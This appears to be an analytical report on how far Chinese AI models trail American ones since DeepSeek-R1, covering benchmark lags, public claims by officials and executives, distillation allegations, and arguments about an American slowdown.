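The day before, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment." The phrase describes the shock well, but the comparison is misleading because the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, while R1 reproduced what OpenAI had already done. Hetzner's article went further and suggested that China had caught up and might be about to overtake the United States. R1's scores supported the claim that China had caught up in mathematics and programming contests, but gave no evidence that it was about to overtake, since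 R1 did not clearly beat o1 at anything in the table.

On the evening of January 27, President Trump told House Republicans in Miami that R1 should be "a wake-up call for our industries." He added that it could be a positive development, because American companies might get the same results for less money, and according to Quartz he also said that "we're always first." He was urging American companies to compete, and did not claim that the race was close. The remark was a brief part of a long speech, for which the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025) lists more than 40 subjects, including AI.

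### Amodei's essay

On January 29, Dario Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the most detailed early response from an American developer. He argued that V3 was more important than R1 and that neither had changed the economics of AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he had called for stronger chip controls a few weeks earlier. He had reasons to play down DeepSeek's success, so his figures need checking.

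Amodei put V3 close to American models seven to ten months older. On the ECI, it was 3.4 to 6.2 months behind. Most of the difference is probably because Amodei compared training dates rather than release dates, and Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet two to five months before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues found V3 roughly equal to GPT-4o, which was seven and a half months old when V3 came out. Amodei's range is toward the high end but reasonable.

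He argued that the cost of training a model of given quality falls about fourfold a year, so by the time of V3 a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost three to four times less than the originals. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, which he estimated should halve the cost again, making it up to eight times cheaper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper, which is no better than the trend.

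The weak point in this argument is the fourfold rate, which Amodei presented as a guess. A 2020 study by his team found that better algorithms brought only a 1.68-fold improvement a year. He thought progress had sped up since, and the older figure leaves out better hardware. But at 1.68-fold a year, V3 should have been little more than three times cheaper, and DeepSeek would have been well ahead of the trend. Nobody outside Anthropic can check what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost. Epoch AI estimates that training it took eight times as much compute as training V3, but labels the estimate speculative.

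Others agreed that V3 built on earlier work. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces V3's sparse design to Google's work on machine translation in 2020 and to a paper DeepSeek had published a year before R1. Amodei gave DeepSeek more credit than his conclusion suggests, calling its engineering innovations genuine and impressive. He also considered it geopolitically significant that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected fall in costs.

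He was less complimentary about R1, writing that it "essentially replicates" o1 and had probably been very cheap to make once V3 existed. DeepSeek later confirmed the low cost with a figure of $294,000. He also suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because it let users read its reasoning, while o1 showed them only the final answer.

Amodei's argument for export controls has held up less well. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei thought smuggling on that scale was possible but that a million chips would be hard to hide. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips were equivalent to 660,000 H100s. Even allowing for newer chips that each count as several H100s, that is far more than the tens of thousands he had in mind.

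### What R1 established

R1 showed that a Chinese company could match most of what the best released American reasoning model did in mathematics and contest programming, within about four months after OpenAI first released such a model. DeepSeek described its method openly and used a modest amount of computing power. Anyone could download R1 and test it, so the results did not rest on the company's word alone.

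The open weights also let R1's abilities spread quickly. DeepSeek used R1's output to train smaller models, including a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen that scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 63.6 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini. But the safety filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service doesn't come with the weights, so people who run R1 themselves don't have one unless they build it. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak tests, R1 gave unsafe answers 86 percent of the time without the filter and 4 percent with it.

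It is less clear how much DeepSeek benefited from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues write that V3's training text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek did not deliberately add such answers in the last part of the main training. Amodei took no position on reports of distillation. If DeepSeek did benefit, the four-month lag would still be correct, but it would be a poorer guide to what DeepSeek could have done alone.

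R1's scores on facts and software show that it did not match American models across all tasks. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, since R1 had millions of users, but it could do little of the agentic work that businesses later paid for.

R1 also did not show that DeepSeek had as much computing power as American companies. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what a major American AI company had, which helps explain how it kept up. He expected the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of chips. R1 needed few chips because it was a small addition to an efficient model, so its success was weak evidence of what would happen when the leading models needed many more.

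### Did the lag stay short?

The ECI and the 17-benchmark study, *How far behind are open models?*, both find that the lag was shortest around R1's release, although the Progress Index shows it shrinking since then. Amodei argued that it was so short because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. Companies were still spending little on it, so going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. At such a "crossover point," any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model. If he was right, other companies should have reached o1's level at about the same time as DeepSeek, and Chinese companies should have taken longer to match the next American models, once this kind of training became expensive.

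The first did happen. In Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025, R1 scores 139.3. xAI's Grok 3 mini, announced 30 days after R1, scores 140.7, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released five days later, scores 141.6. The margins of error for these three models overlap. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed in March with 144.0. DeepSeek was one of several companies that caught up with OpenAI that winter, and the only Chinese one among these four.

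The lag grew in 2025 but not in 2026. R1 passed o1-mini's ECI score 4.3 months after o1-mini's release. The full o1 followed in December 2024. R1's May 2025 update fell just short of its score, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking passed it that July, so the lag was between five and seven months. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no Chinese model passed it until around January 2026, about nine months later. But a Chinese model passed Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, within six months. R1's lag thus seems to have been short in good part because the method was at an early stage, but that did not mean the lag would keep growing.

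Cloutier and colleagues expect nearly the opposite. In their account, an American company jumps ahead with each new kind of model, and the gap closes as others work out how it did so. That fits the agentic models of 2026 better than the reasoning models of 2025. With reasoning models, DeepSeek came close early and then fell further behind as OpenAI and Google improved theirs.

R1 may also have looked closer to the frontier than it was because OpenAI had not yet released o3, which it had announced on December 20, 2024, a month before R1 came out. The version of o3 released in April 2025 scores seven points higher than R1 on the ECI, equal to about half a year of progress. If the December version was nearly as good, OpenAI already had a much better reasoning model while people were comparing R1 with o1.

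Amodei's strongest prediction was that it would "rapidly cease to be true" that several companies could make good reasoning models. He was wrong. Alibaba and Moonshot released open-weight reasoning models in 2025 that scored well above R1, and Z.ai joined them in 2026 with GLM-5.2.

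## What governments and companies have claimed since DeepSeek-R1

Before 2025, most people who estimated the American lead gave it in years. Since DeepSeek released R1, they have mostly used months, which makes their claims easier to check.

The table lists ten statements and the ECI lag on the day each was made, calculated from the September 2026 scores. The lag is again given as a range, but here counted back from the day of the statement. A dash marks a claim made without a known request.

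| Date | Speaker | Claim | Request | ECI lag, months | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 13, 2025 | OpenAI | US lead "not wide" and narrowing | Consider banning Chinese models; allow AI training as fair use | 2.8–6.0 | Plausible but vague |
| May 8, 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | US ahead by "not a huge amount of time" | Infrastructure, light regulation | 4.7–7.8 | Too vague |
| June 10, 2025 | David Sacks, White House | 3–6 months | Less regulation | 5.7–8.9 | Within range |
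| November 5, 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | China "nanoseconds" behind | Winning developers worldwide | 6.7–7.2 | Outside |
| January 20, 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 6 months | – | 9.2–9.7 | Outside, but within a week later |
| January 21, 2026 | President Trump | US ahead "by a lot" | – | 9.2–9.7 | Too vague |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | 3–6 months | – | 5–7 | Within range |
| June 2026 | David Sacks, no longer in office | 6–9 months | No "FDA for AI," one federal rulebook | 6–7 | Within range |
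| July 18, 2026 | Ryan Fedasiuk, American Enterprise Institute | Approaching "a matter of weeks" | – | 4.4–5.4 | Outside, but right on another index |
| October 9, 2026 | Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University | 2–3 months | – | No data | Within range on another index |

### Estimates in months

Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto "czar," first estimated the American lead about a week after R1 came out, putting it at three to six months in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He repeated that range in June 2025 and called it "a very close race," as Alper (2025) reported in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*. The White House later clarified that he meant models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

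His range overlapped the ECI bracket both times, even though the bracket rose from 1.4–4.5 months in late January to 5.7–8.9 months in June. It rose because the best Chinese model still scored slightly below OpenAI's o1.

A year later, Sacks said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead," according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. The lag measured by the ECI was six or seven months, within the same range as when he had said three to six months. His new figure also fits the eight-month lag that CAISI had published for DeepSeek V4 Pro about five weeks earlier, though he may not have had that in mind.

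Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Chinese models were six months behind. At the time, the best Chinese model scored below OpenAI's nine-month-old o3 on the ECI, so by that measure his estimate was about three months too low. Seven days later Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, and the estimated gap fell to between 5.7 and 7.6 months. That range includes his figure, so the error seems minor.

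The timing was even more awkward for America's AI Action Plan. The White House published it on July 23, 2025, when the bracket was 7.2 to 10.3 months. Two days later, Alibaba released Qwen3-235B Thinking, which cut the bracket to between 3.3 and 3.8 months. The plan's proposals, as summarized in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), include removing regulations, supporting open-source AI, building infrastructure, and evaluating foreign models. Such evaluations could at least provide better evidence for later claims, and CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models that September.

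### Claims without a number

The Action Plan began with a public consultation. OpenAI's submission, from its global affairs chief Lehane (2025), reached the White House on March 13, 2025. In a statement that day, OpenAI called the American lead "not wide" and "narrowing," according to MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025).

It was reasonable to call the gap "not wide". "Narrowing" was an accurate description of the previous year, when the lag had fallen from 14 months or more to a few months, but not of the rest of 2025. The lag had already begun to grow again because no better Chinese model had appeared, and by January 2026 it was over nine months.

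The Chinese state media outlet CGTN (2025) also covered the letter, reporting that Lehane "acknowledged" that DeepSeek's progress suggested a shrinking American advantage but "claimed" that DeepSeek could pose security threats. These verbs make the first point sound like a concession and the second like an allegation, though both came from the same letter by a competitor of DeepSeek.

When the government released the public's comments in April, the White House (2025) said that America "is, and must remain" the global leader in AI. America did lead on every index of model capability, but the claim that it led would have been true whether the lead was two weeks or two years.

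At a Senate hearing on May 8, 2025, Altman described America's lead as both significant and short. He said in his opening statement that America was leading "so significantly," according to the transcript in Lima-Strong (2025), *Transcript*. When Senator Ted Cruz later asked how close China was, he replied that it was hard to say but that the lead was "not a huge amount of time," as Fox Business' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reported. Both answers can be true, because a five-month lead is short but still significant to a customer choosing between models. Altman didn't give a length in either answer, so the senators could not have known from them whether he meant five months or 15.

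Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, went further on November 5, telling the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race" and then saying in a statement that it was "nanoseconds behind America," according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). He complained that American states might produce 50 new regulations while Beijing subsidized energy for companies using Chinese chips. *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025) lists other reasons he gave, including China's research talent and the risk that the American ban on selling it the best chips would spur Beijing to catch up.

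Huang's "nanoseconds" is a figure of speech, but the best Chinese model was about seven months behind at the time. His prediction that China will win can't be checked, because he gave no date and didn't say what winning would mean. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported that he considered Nvidia "generations ahead" of China in chip technology, which the figures on computing power support.

On January 13, 2026, President Trump said that America was leading China in AI "by a tremendous amount," and on January 16 and 21 he said it was leading "by a lot." The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated this "Half True" in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026), because experts and company heads put Chinese models only a few months behind.

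That verdict may be slightly harsh on Trump's claim as it applies to models. When he spoke, the ECI lag was close to its longest since R1, although Baidu's Ernie 5.0 ranked ninth on the Arena leaderboard soon afterward. For chips, "by a lot" was correct, because American companies owned at least five times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies. If someone says only that America leads "in AI", they could mean models or chips, so a fact-checker has to cover both in a single verdict.

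### From a lead to a countdown

Altman had been asked how far ahead America was. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported his answer as a warning that America had "not a huge amount of time" before China reached parity or overtook it. The report turned a statement about how far China lagged into a forecast of when it would catch up, which Altman had not made in that sentence.

The best American model on the day of the hearing was o3. No Chinese model passed it until Kimi K2.5, almost nine months later, and by then American companies had models that scored about seven ECI points higher than o3.

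In June 2025, the hardware writer Zuhair reported Sacks as suggesting that Chinese models were three months away from parity. Three months later, the best Chinese model was 4.8 to 5.4 months behind. This does not count against Sacks if he meant only that the Chinese models of June resembled American ones from three to six months earlier.

A headline again misstated a claim about the gap, this time in coverage of Kimi K3. Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks." The sub-headline of Shen (2026), *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, says the model is narrowing the gap "within 'weeks'," which confuses the size of the gap with the time it takes to narrow it.

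Some people do mean the forecast, including Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He told Tuquero that a Chinese company matches the best new American model in roughly six to 18 months. By the ECI, Chinese companies took about seven months to pass o1, nine to pass o3 and six to pass Gemini 3 Pro. All three times are in the lower half of his range, so he was somewhat pessimistic about China, or cautious. But unlike most of the others, he said what he was estimating.

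### Two readings of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Two days later, Fedasiuk argued in the report "China has caught up in frontier AI" that the model had overturned the conventional estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by six to eight months. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks." At about the same time, scaling01 concluded that Chinese models had not caught up and would not on current trends.

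They were looking at the same model and many of the same scores. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5, which was five weeks old, and GPT-5.6 Sol. It had passed Claude Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks old. On that index, it is accurate to say both that the gap was "a matter of weeks" and that the two best models in the world were American. scaling01 preferred the ECI, on which Kimi K3 was more than four months behind.

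An official could use the joint British and American test of Kimi K3's hacking ability to argue either that America leads or that China is closing in. On the simulated network, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps, K3 averaged 17, and GLM-5.2, which is a month older, averaged 11. The 11.5 steps between K3 and the American models support the first claim, and the six steps gained since GLM-5.2 support the second. Both claims can be accurate because the size of the gap and the speed at which Chinese models are improving are different quantities.

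However, to show that China was closing in, the second official also needs evidence that American models gained fewer than six steps over the same month. A rise in Chinese scores alone shows only that Chinese models are getting better, which nobody disputes.

People also disagreed about whether K3 was a surprise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If so, people were mistaking fast but steady progress for a sudden jump. The score later rose by almost two points, which put K3 above the trend but still not within weeks of the frontier on that index.

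By mid-September Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Intelligence Index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, took this as a sign that "China's AI lead is fluid," although K3 had only been third. The story's headline still described China as closing the gap. In the ECI data of September 1, K3 was the best Chinese model, but its lag had grown to between 5.9 and 6.8 months. That was nearly as long as the conventional estimate, which Fedasiuk thought K3 had overturned.

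In response to Moonshot's K3, Trump threatened to block access to Chinese models in the United States, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property, DW reported. These accusations concerned how Moonshot had built the model rather than how good it was. Beijing called them baseless and described the threats as "technological bullying."

### Chinese assessments

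DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro trailed the frontier by three to six months. This is the most useful Chinese statement of the period because it came from the developer, was about a specific model and was less flattering than the company's test results.

Most other Chinese claims are less specific. In October 2026 China Daily collected several under a headline about China narrowing the gap. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, said China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and was now two to three months behind, or about one generation of models.

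His figure for the current gap is a little optimistic but defensible. Two weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 1.7 to 4.5 months behind on the Progress Index. But his figure doesn't describe the whole period since R1, because the ECI lag was above four months for most of 2025.

The earlier figure is harder to support. On the ECI, the lag was 14 months in May 2024, and much of the later fall came that September with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, before DeepSeek-V3 or R1 existed. DW puts the starting point even higher, at "up to five years," and Chow cites experts who estimated three years or more in late 2022. The ECI has no scores for Chinese models from 2022, so the older estimates could have been right at the time. But saying that the lag fell from five years to a few months makes the recent catch-up seem much more dramatic than it looks in the ECI scores.

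The China Daily article also cites two sets of figures that conflict. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and about 3 percent in October, but Stanford's AI Index already had it at 2.7 percent in March. The two sources presumably used different scales, so their figures can't be combined into one trend.

Later in the same article, Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a government-affiliated research academy, said that Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic abilities and sometimes better in Chinese. But he said they were weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools, and that China still lagged in original innovation. Another problem, he said, was that different Chinese chips use different software, so developers have to spend time adapting their models to each kind.

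Test results support his remark about reasoning, since DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. His remark about tools was soon out of date, because Kimi K3.1 Pro took first place on a test of command-line work.

Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and a co-founder of Z.ai, said China still had to catch up in advanced chips, the basic architecture of AI models and the wider technology ecosystem. He wanted China to produce more breakthroughs of its own instead of improving on existing approaches. His point resembles what DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 about originality and imitation. A lag in months doesn't measure originality, since a country could copy every advance within eight weeks without ever producing one.

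### The same gap, different requests

People have cited a small American lead to argue for many different policies. OpenAI wanted the government to consider banning Chinese models and to let companies train on copyrighted material. At the Senate hearing, Altman said that requiring developers to have their systems vetted before release would be "disastrous." Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, asked for export rules simple enough that other countries could easily buy American technology. Senator Cruz planned a bill to create what he called a sandbox, which would exempt AI companies from some regulation.

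People who agree about the gap disagree about whether to export chips to China. Huang warned that banning sales would drive China to close the gap. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Tuquero that export controls were the government's only way to slow China down. On January 13, 2026, the day Trump claimed a "tremendous" lead, his administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, with a 25 percent tariff and a limit of half the number it sells to American customers. If the lead depends on chips, as McGuire and Sheehan both think, selling them to China reduces it, even though a large lead might seem to make such sales safer.

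Sacks warned against excess regulation when he put the American lead at three to six months. When he put it at six to nine, he repeated the warning because "every month counts." The two warnings are consistent, since a month can matter with either lead, but his argument depended little on the size of the gap.

The number of months each policy would add to or take from the American lead would matter more, but the speakers gave no such estimates in these statements. A six-month lead could survive a rule that delays American companies by two weeks, but not one that delays them by a year. Sacks did not say how long an "FDA for AI" would delay them, and OpenAI did not say how much a ban on Chinese models in the United States would slow developers in China.

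Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the senators that the number one factor in the race was whose technology the rest of the world adopted most broadly. By that standard, America could always have the best model and still lose. *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, a letter in a mid-2025 newsletter, said America was still ahead but described "a path for China to surpass" it through open-weight models and chip manufacturing. It urged democratic countries to remove roadblocks to AI development. OpenAI wrote in an October 2025 letter that the lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy, and praised the government for speeding up the approval of energy projects.

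### Have the claims moved toward the evidence?

Numerical estimates of the gap are closer to the ECI lag than they used to be. In May 2024 Schmidt put the gap at two to three years, at least ten months more than the ECI lag of 14 months at the time. All the estimates in the table that are given in months fall within about three and a half months of the ECI bracket.

This is partly because there is less room to be wrong. By the same scores, someone who had said "six months" every day from R1's release until September 2026 would never have been more than about three and a half months outside the bracket either. Sacks and Hassabis's record is no better than one would expect from people who had learned the rough answer once and kept repeating it, though they may follow the measurements closely.

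A better test of convergence is whether estimates change when the lag does. Sacks's estimate stayed the same between January and June 2025, when the lag grew by about four months, then rose over the following year, when the ECI showed no clear increase. Fedasiuk changed his estimate within two days of new evidence, but that evidence was one model's result on one index. His estimate and Sacks's, given six weeks apart, differed by about five to eight months. That is a wide difference for two people looking at public data, though the Intelligence Index and CAISI differ by about as much.

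Claims without numbers have not converged. Between early November 2025 and late January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was nanoseconds behind, and President Trump said that America led by a lot. The measured lag was between seven and ten months throughout that period. Neither claim seems definite enough for evidence to disprove.

Claims that the gap has closed still go furthest beyond the evidence. The claim that Kimi K3 had "caught up" was wrong on every overall index, including the one most favorable to it. The claim that the gap had "effectively closed" relied on a percentage that would have been small in almost any year. The claim that China will win may turn out to be true, but the capability scores so far don't show a Chinese model about to take the lead.

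Other claims overstate the gap. The phrase "by a lot" is badly out of date if it means a lead of years in models. The nine-month lag that Ahmed warned of is a forecast. It would have been too long as a description of late November 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on the Progress Index.

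## Whether the lag would last if American developers slowed down

If Chinese models are only months behind, a pause in the United States would seem to let China take the lead. Schmidt made a version of this argument in 2023, when he opposed a six-month pause. The argument returned in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had all spoken in favor of slowing down. Leavy (2026) put the conclusion in the headline, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

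### The argument and its missing number

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The American lead is short.
2. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would keep improving at about their present speed.
3. The pause would last longer than they need to catch up.
4. Having drawn level, they would pull ahead.
5. The harm from a Chinese lead would outweigh whatever the pause achieved.

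Benchmarks support the claim that the American lead is short. They can't show how fast Chinese developers would improve if American developers slowed down, because every measurement of Chinese progress comes from a period when American models were improving too. Without American advances to follow, Chinese developers might improve just as fast or much more slowly.

Without knowing that speed, nobody can say how long a pause would be too long. The closest thing anyone has estimated is the forward-looking lag, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. But forecasters usually get it by extending the follower's trend, which assumes the speed won't change.

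### Homegrown and American-derived capability

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (December 1, 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer proposed asking instead what would happen to the gap if the United States slowed down. They support "pacing," a deliberate slowdown at the frontier, and want American companies to do it even if the US government can't reach a deal with China. Whether that is safe depends largely on whether China would catch up in the meantime.

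They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and an American-derived part. The American-derived part comes from distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, researchers returning from the United States, purchased training environments (sets of practice tasks for reinforcement learning), and the use of American models to speed up Chinese research. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively fixable.

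*America First*, an essay written soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, points out a tension between two claims that some people make together, that China might overtake the United States and that its companies depend on copying American models. If they do depend on copying, slowing American development might slow everyone, without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and suggests measuring how much each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. No such measure seems to exist yet.

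Copying mainly helps companies catch up rather than overtake, which removes part of the tension. Chinese developers would also keep some of the American help they now get if American developers slowed down. Smuggled chips would keep running, Chinese programmers could go on using any American model they can reach, and companies that sell training environments might still want customers. A slowdown would mainly deprive Chinese developers of better models to learn from and new ideas to copy.

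### A worked example

Suppose the follower is eight index points behind and gains 14 points a year, roughly the position of the best open-weight models in early 2026. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't slow down, the follower catches up in about seven months. If half the follower's speed came from the leader's progress, it gains seven points a year and needs about 14 months.

A slowdown need not be a full stop. Let $G$ be the gap, $v$ the speed of both sides before the slowdown, $s$ the fraction of that speed the leader keeps, and $f$ the share of the follower's speed that depends on the leader's progress. The leader then improves at $sv$ and the follower at $(1-f)v + fsv$. The follower gains on the leader by the difference between the two, which simplifies to $v(1-f)(1-s)$, so the time to catch up is

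$$T = \frac{G}{v\,(1-f)\,(1-s)}$$

With $G = 8$ and $v = 14$, this gives:

| Share of the follower's speed that depends on the leader | Leader stops | Leader runs at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 14 months |
| A quarter | 9 months | 18 months |
| Half | 14 months | 27 months |
| Three quarters | 27 months | 55 months |

The same eight-point gap can last anywhere from seven months to more than four years. Measuring the gap more accurately would narrow that range only a little, because most of it comes from two numbers that no benchmark measures.

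The formula assumes that the follower slows as soon as the leader does, which probably makes the case for slowing down look stronger than it is. A follower that learns from the leader's best public model can keep doing so until it has matched that model, so it might still catch a stopped leader in seven months and slow down only afterwards. One year into the pause, it would be about three points ahead, compared with six points ahead if it had never depended on the leader and one point behind if it had lost half its speed from the start. American companies could bring the result closer to that last case by blocking distillation, which may be why tilmanr and Schaeffer care so much about whether that can be done.

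The starting speed is uncertain too. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot gains 13.8 ECI points a year and Z.ai 16.2, while a line through all the Chinese record-setters since R1 rises 10.7 points a year. At those speeds, Chinese developers would close an eight-point gap in six to nine months if the leader stopped improving.

scaling01 also extended the trend for Chinese models as a group. It reaches the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview on March 7, 2027, with a 90 percent interval from late December to mid-June. That is 11 months after Anthropic launched the model, so it doubles as a forecast of what would have happened if American developers had stopped there and China had carried on as before. On the Progress Index, though, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Mythos Preview's public near-equivalent, Claude Fable 5, only six and a half months after that launch. Even with the follower's speed held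 fixed, then, the forecast depends heavily on the index.

### What American companies and agencies allege

The allegations of distillation became much more specific in 2026. In February, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security. Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee quotes the phrase "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" from OpenAI's memo. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

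The US government made similar accusations in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. A State Department cable then named the same three companies as Anthropic had, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable 5.

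The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory on September 8. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement."

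The Chinese government rejected the charges. Its embassy called the April claim "pure slander," in the words of a headline in PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. After the September advisory, the foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited China's progress to scientific self-reliance, Osmonbekov reported. DeepSeek's earlier denial covered only the last part of V3's main training.

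### Why estimates of distillation's importance differ

If the published numbers are right, distillation happened on a large scale, but they don't show how much it helped. If each of the 16 million replies from Claude was 1,000 tokens long, they would total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. But even a small amount of text can matter a great deal late in training, especially if it shows a model how to work through long tasks. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples in the later fine-tuning of R1, a twentieth of the number of replies from Claude.

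People also disagree because "distillation" can mean several things. In the strict sense, as scaling01 notes, it requires access to the stronger model's inner workings, but the term can also cover having a stronger model grade a weaker one's answers. A company that used another company's model only for grading might honestly say that it never trained on that company's text.

Some analysts look for indirect evidence in test scores. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 did well on general benchmarks and badly at hacking because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot could have copied Claude's programming skills but not its hacking skills. This is plausible, but in CAISI's tests GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, and the agencies accuse its developer, Z.ai, of distillation too. Uneven scores could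 also reflect what each company chose to train for.

scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for a sudden acceleration. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. But scaling01 doesn't trust this as a measure of distillation, and lists other explanations, among them luck, the ease of following a known path, and training aimed at popular public tests.

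The gap in spending also makes outsiders suspect copying. Epoch AI's figures show that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company that stays within months of the frontier on a budget that small must be unusually efficient, or copying, or both. The agencies also claimed that distillation let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it put at $5.6 million. That seems unfair, because DeepSeek had stated what the figure left out.

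Most of the detailed evidence comes from American companies that compete with the accused, and from a government that was already restricting China's access to chips. Only they could have seen the traffic, so their reports shouldn't be dismissed because of their interest in the matter. That interest does call for caution about a word like "core," which is a judgment about how much Chinese companies could do without American models, something server logs can't show.

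American developers also copy from Chinese ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models, which is usually legal when the weights are open. Some Chinese progress therefore feeds back into American products, though this doesn't show that the two sides depend on each other equally.

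### Reasons to expect China to keep going

Chinese developers have invented enough on their own that they would probably keep making progress if American developers slowed down. *America First*, which is sympathetic to the idea that they depend on American models, says they pioneered several techniques that American companies have since made central to their own designs. They also rely less than they once did on American models as research tools. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 was at the frontier alongside Fable 5 in writing kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a chip runs an experiment. A Chinese researcher without access to Claude could use K3 to write them.

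Domestic chips matter more the longer a slowdown lasts. Huawei's production is growing in absolute terms, so Chinese developers would have more computing power after two years than after six months, even without smuggled chips. But they could still fall further behind American companies in computing power, because Nvidia's output is growing faster and American companies could keep buying chips during a pause in training. An Anthropic policy paper from May, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, attributes China's closeness to the frontier to smuggled chips, foreign data centers and distillation, none of which is homegrown. If the November rules on remote access and the action against distillation set Chinese developers back as much as Ahmed fears, those developers would slow down whether or not American companies did.

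The most serious objection to slowing down is that AI may soon speed up AI research, and the first developer to reach that stage could turn a small lead into a large one. At 14 index points a year, a five-month lead equals about six points, but it would equal more than 17 if progress became three times as fast. A leader that stopped just before this stage would risk losing its lead, since a follower eight points behind and improving at 42 points a year would catch up in ten weeks.

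In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) accepts that AI will speed up research but still concludes that the United States has room to slow down. Parrack argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, and that a few months' lead in research matters less. One leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, but this might make its research only 1.9 times as fast (close to the square root of 3.5), because research is hard to divide among more machines.

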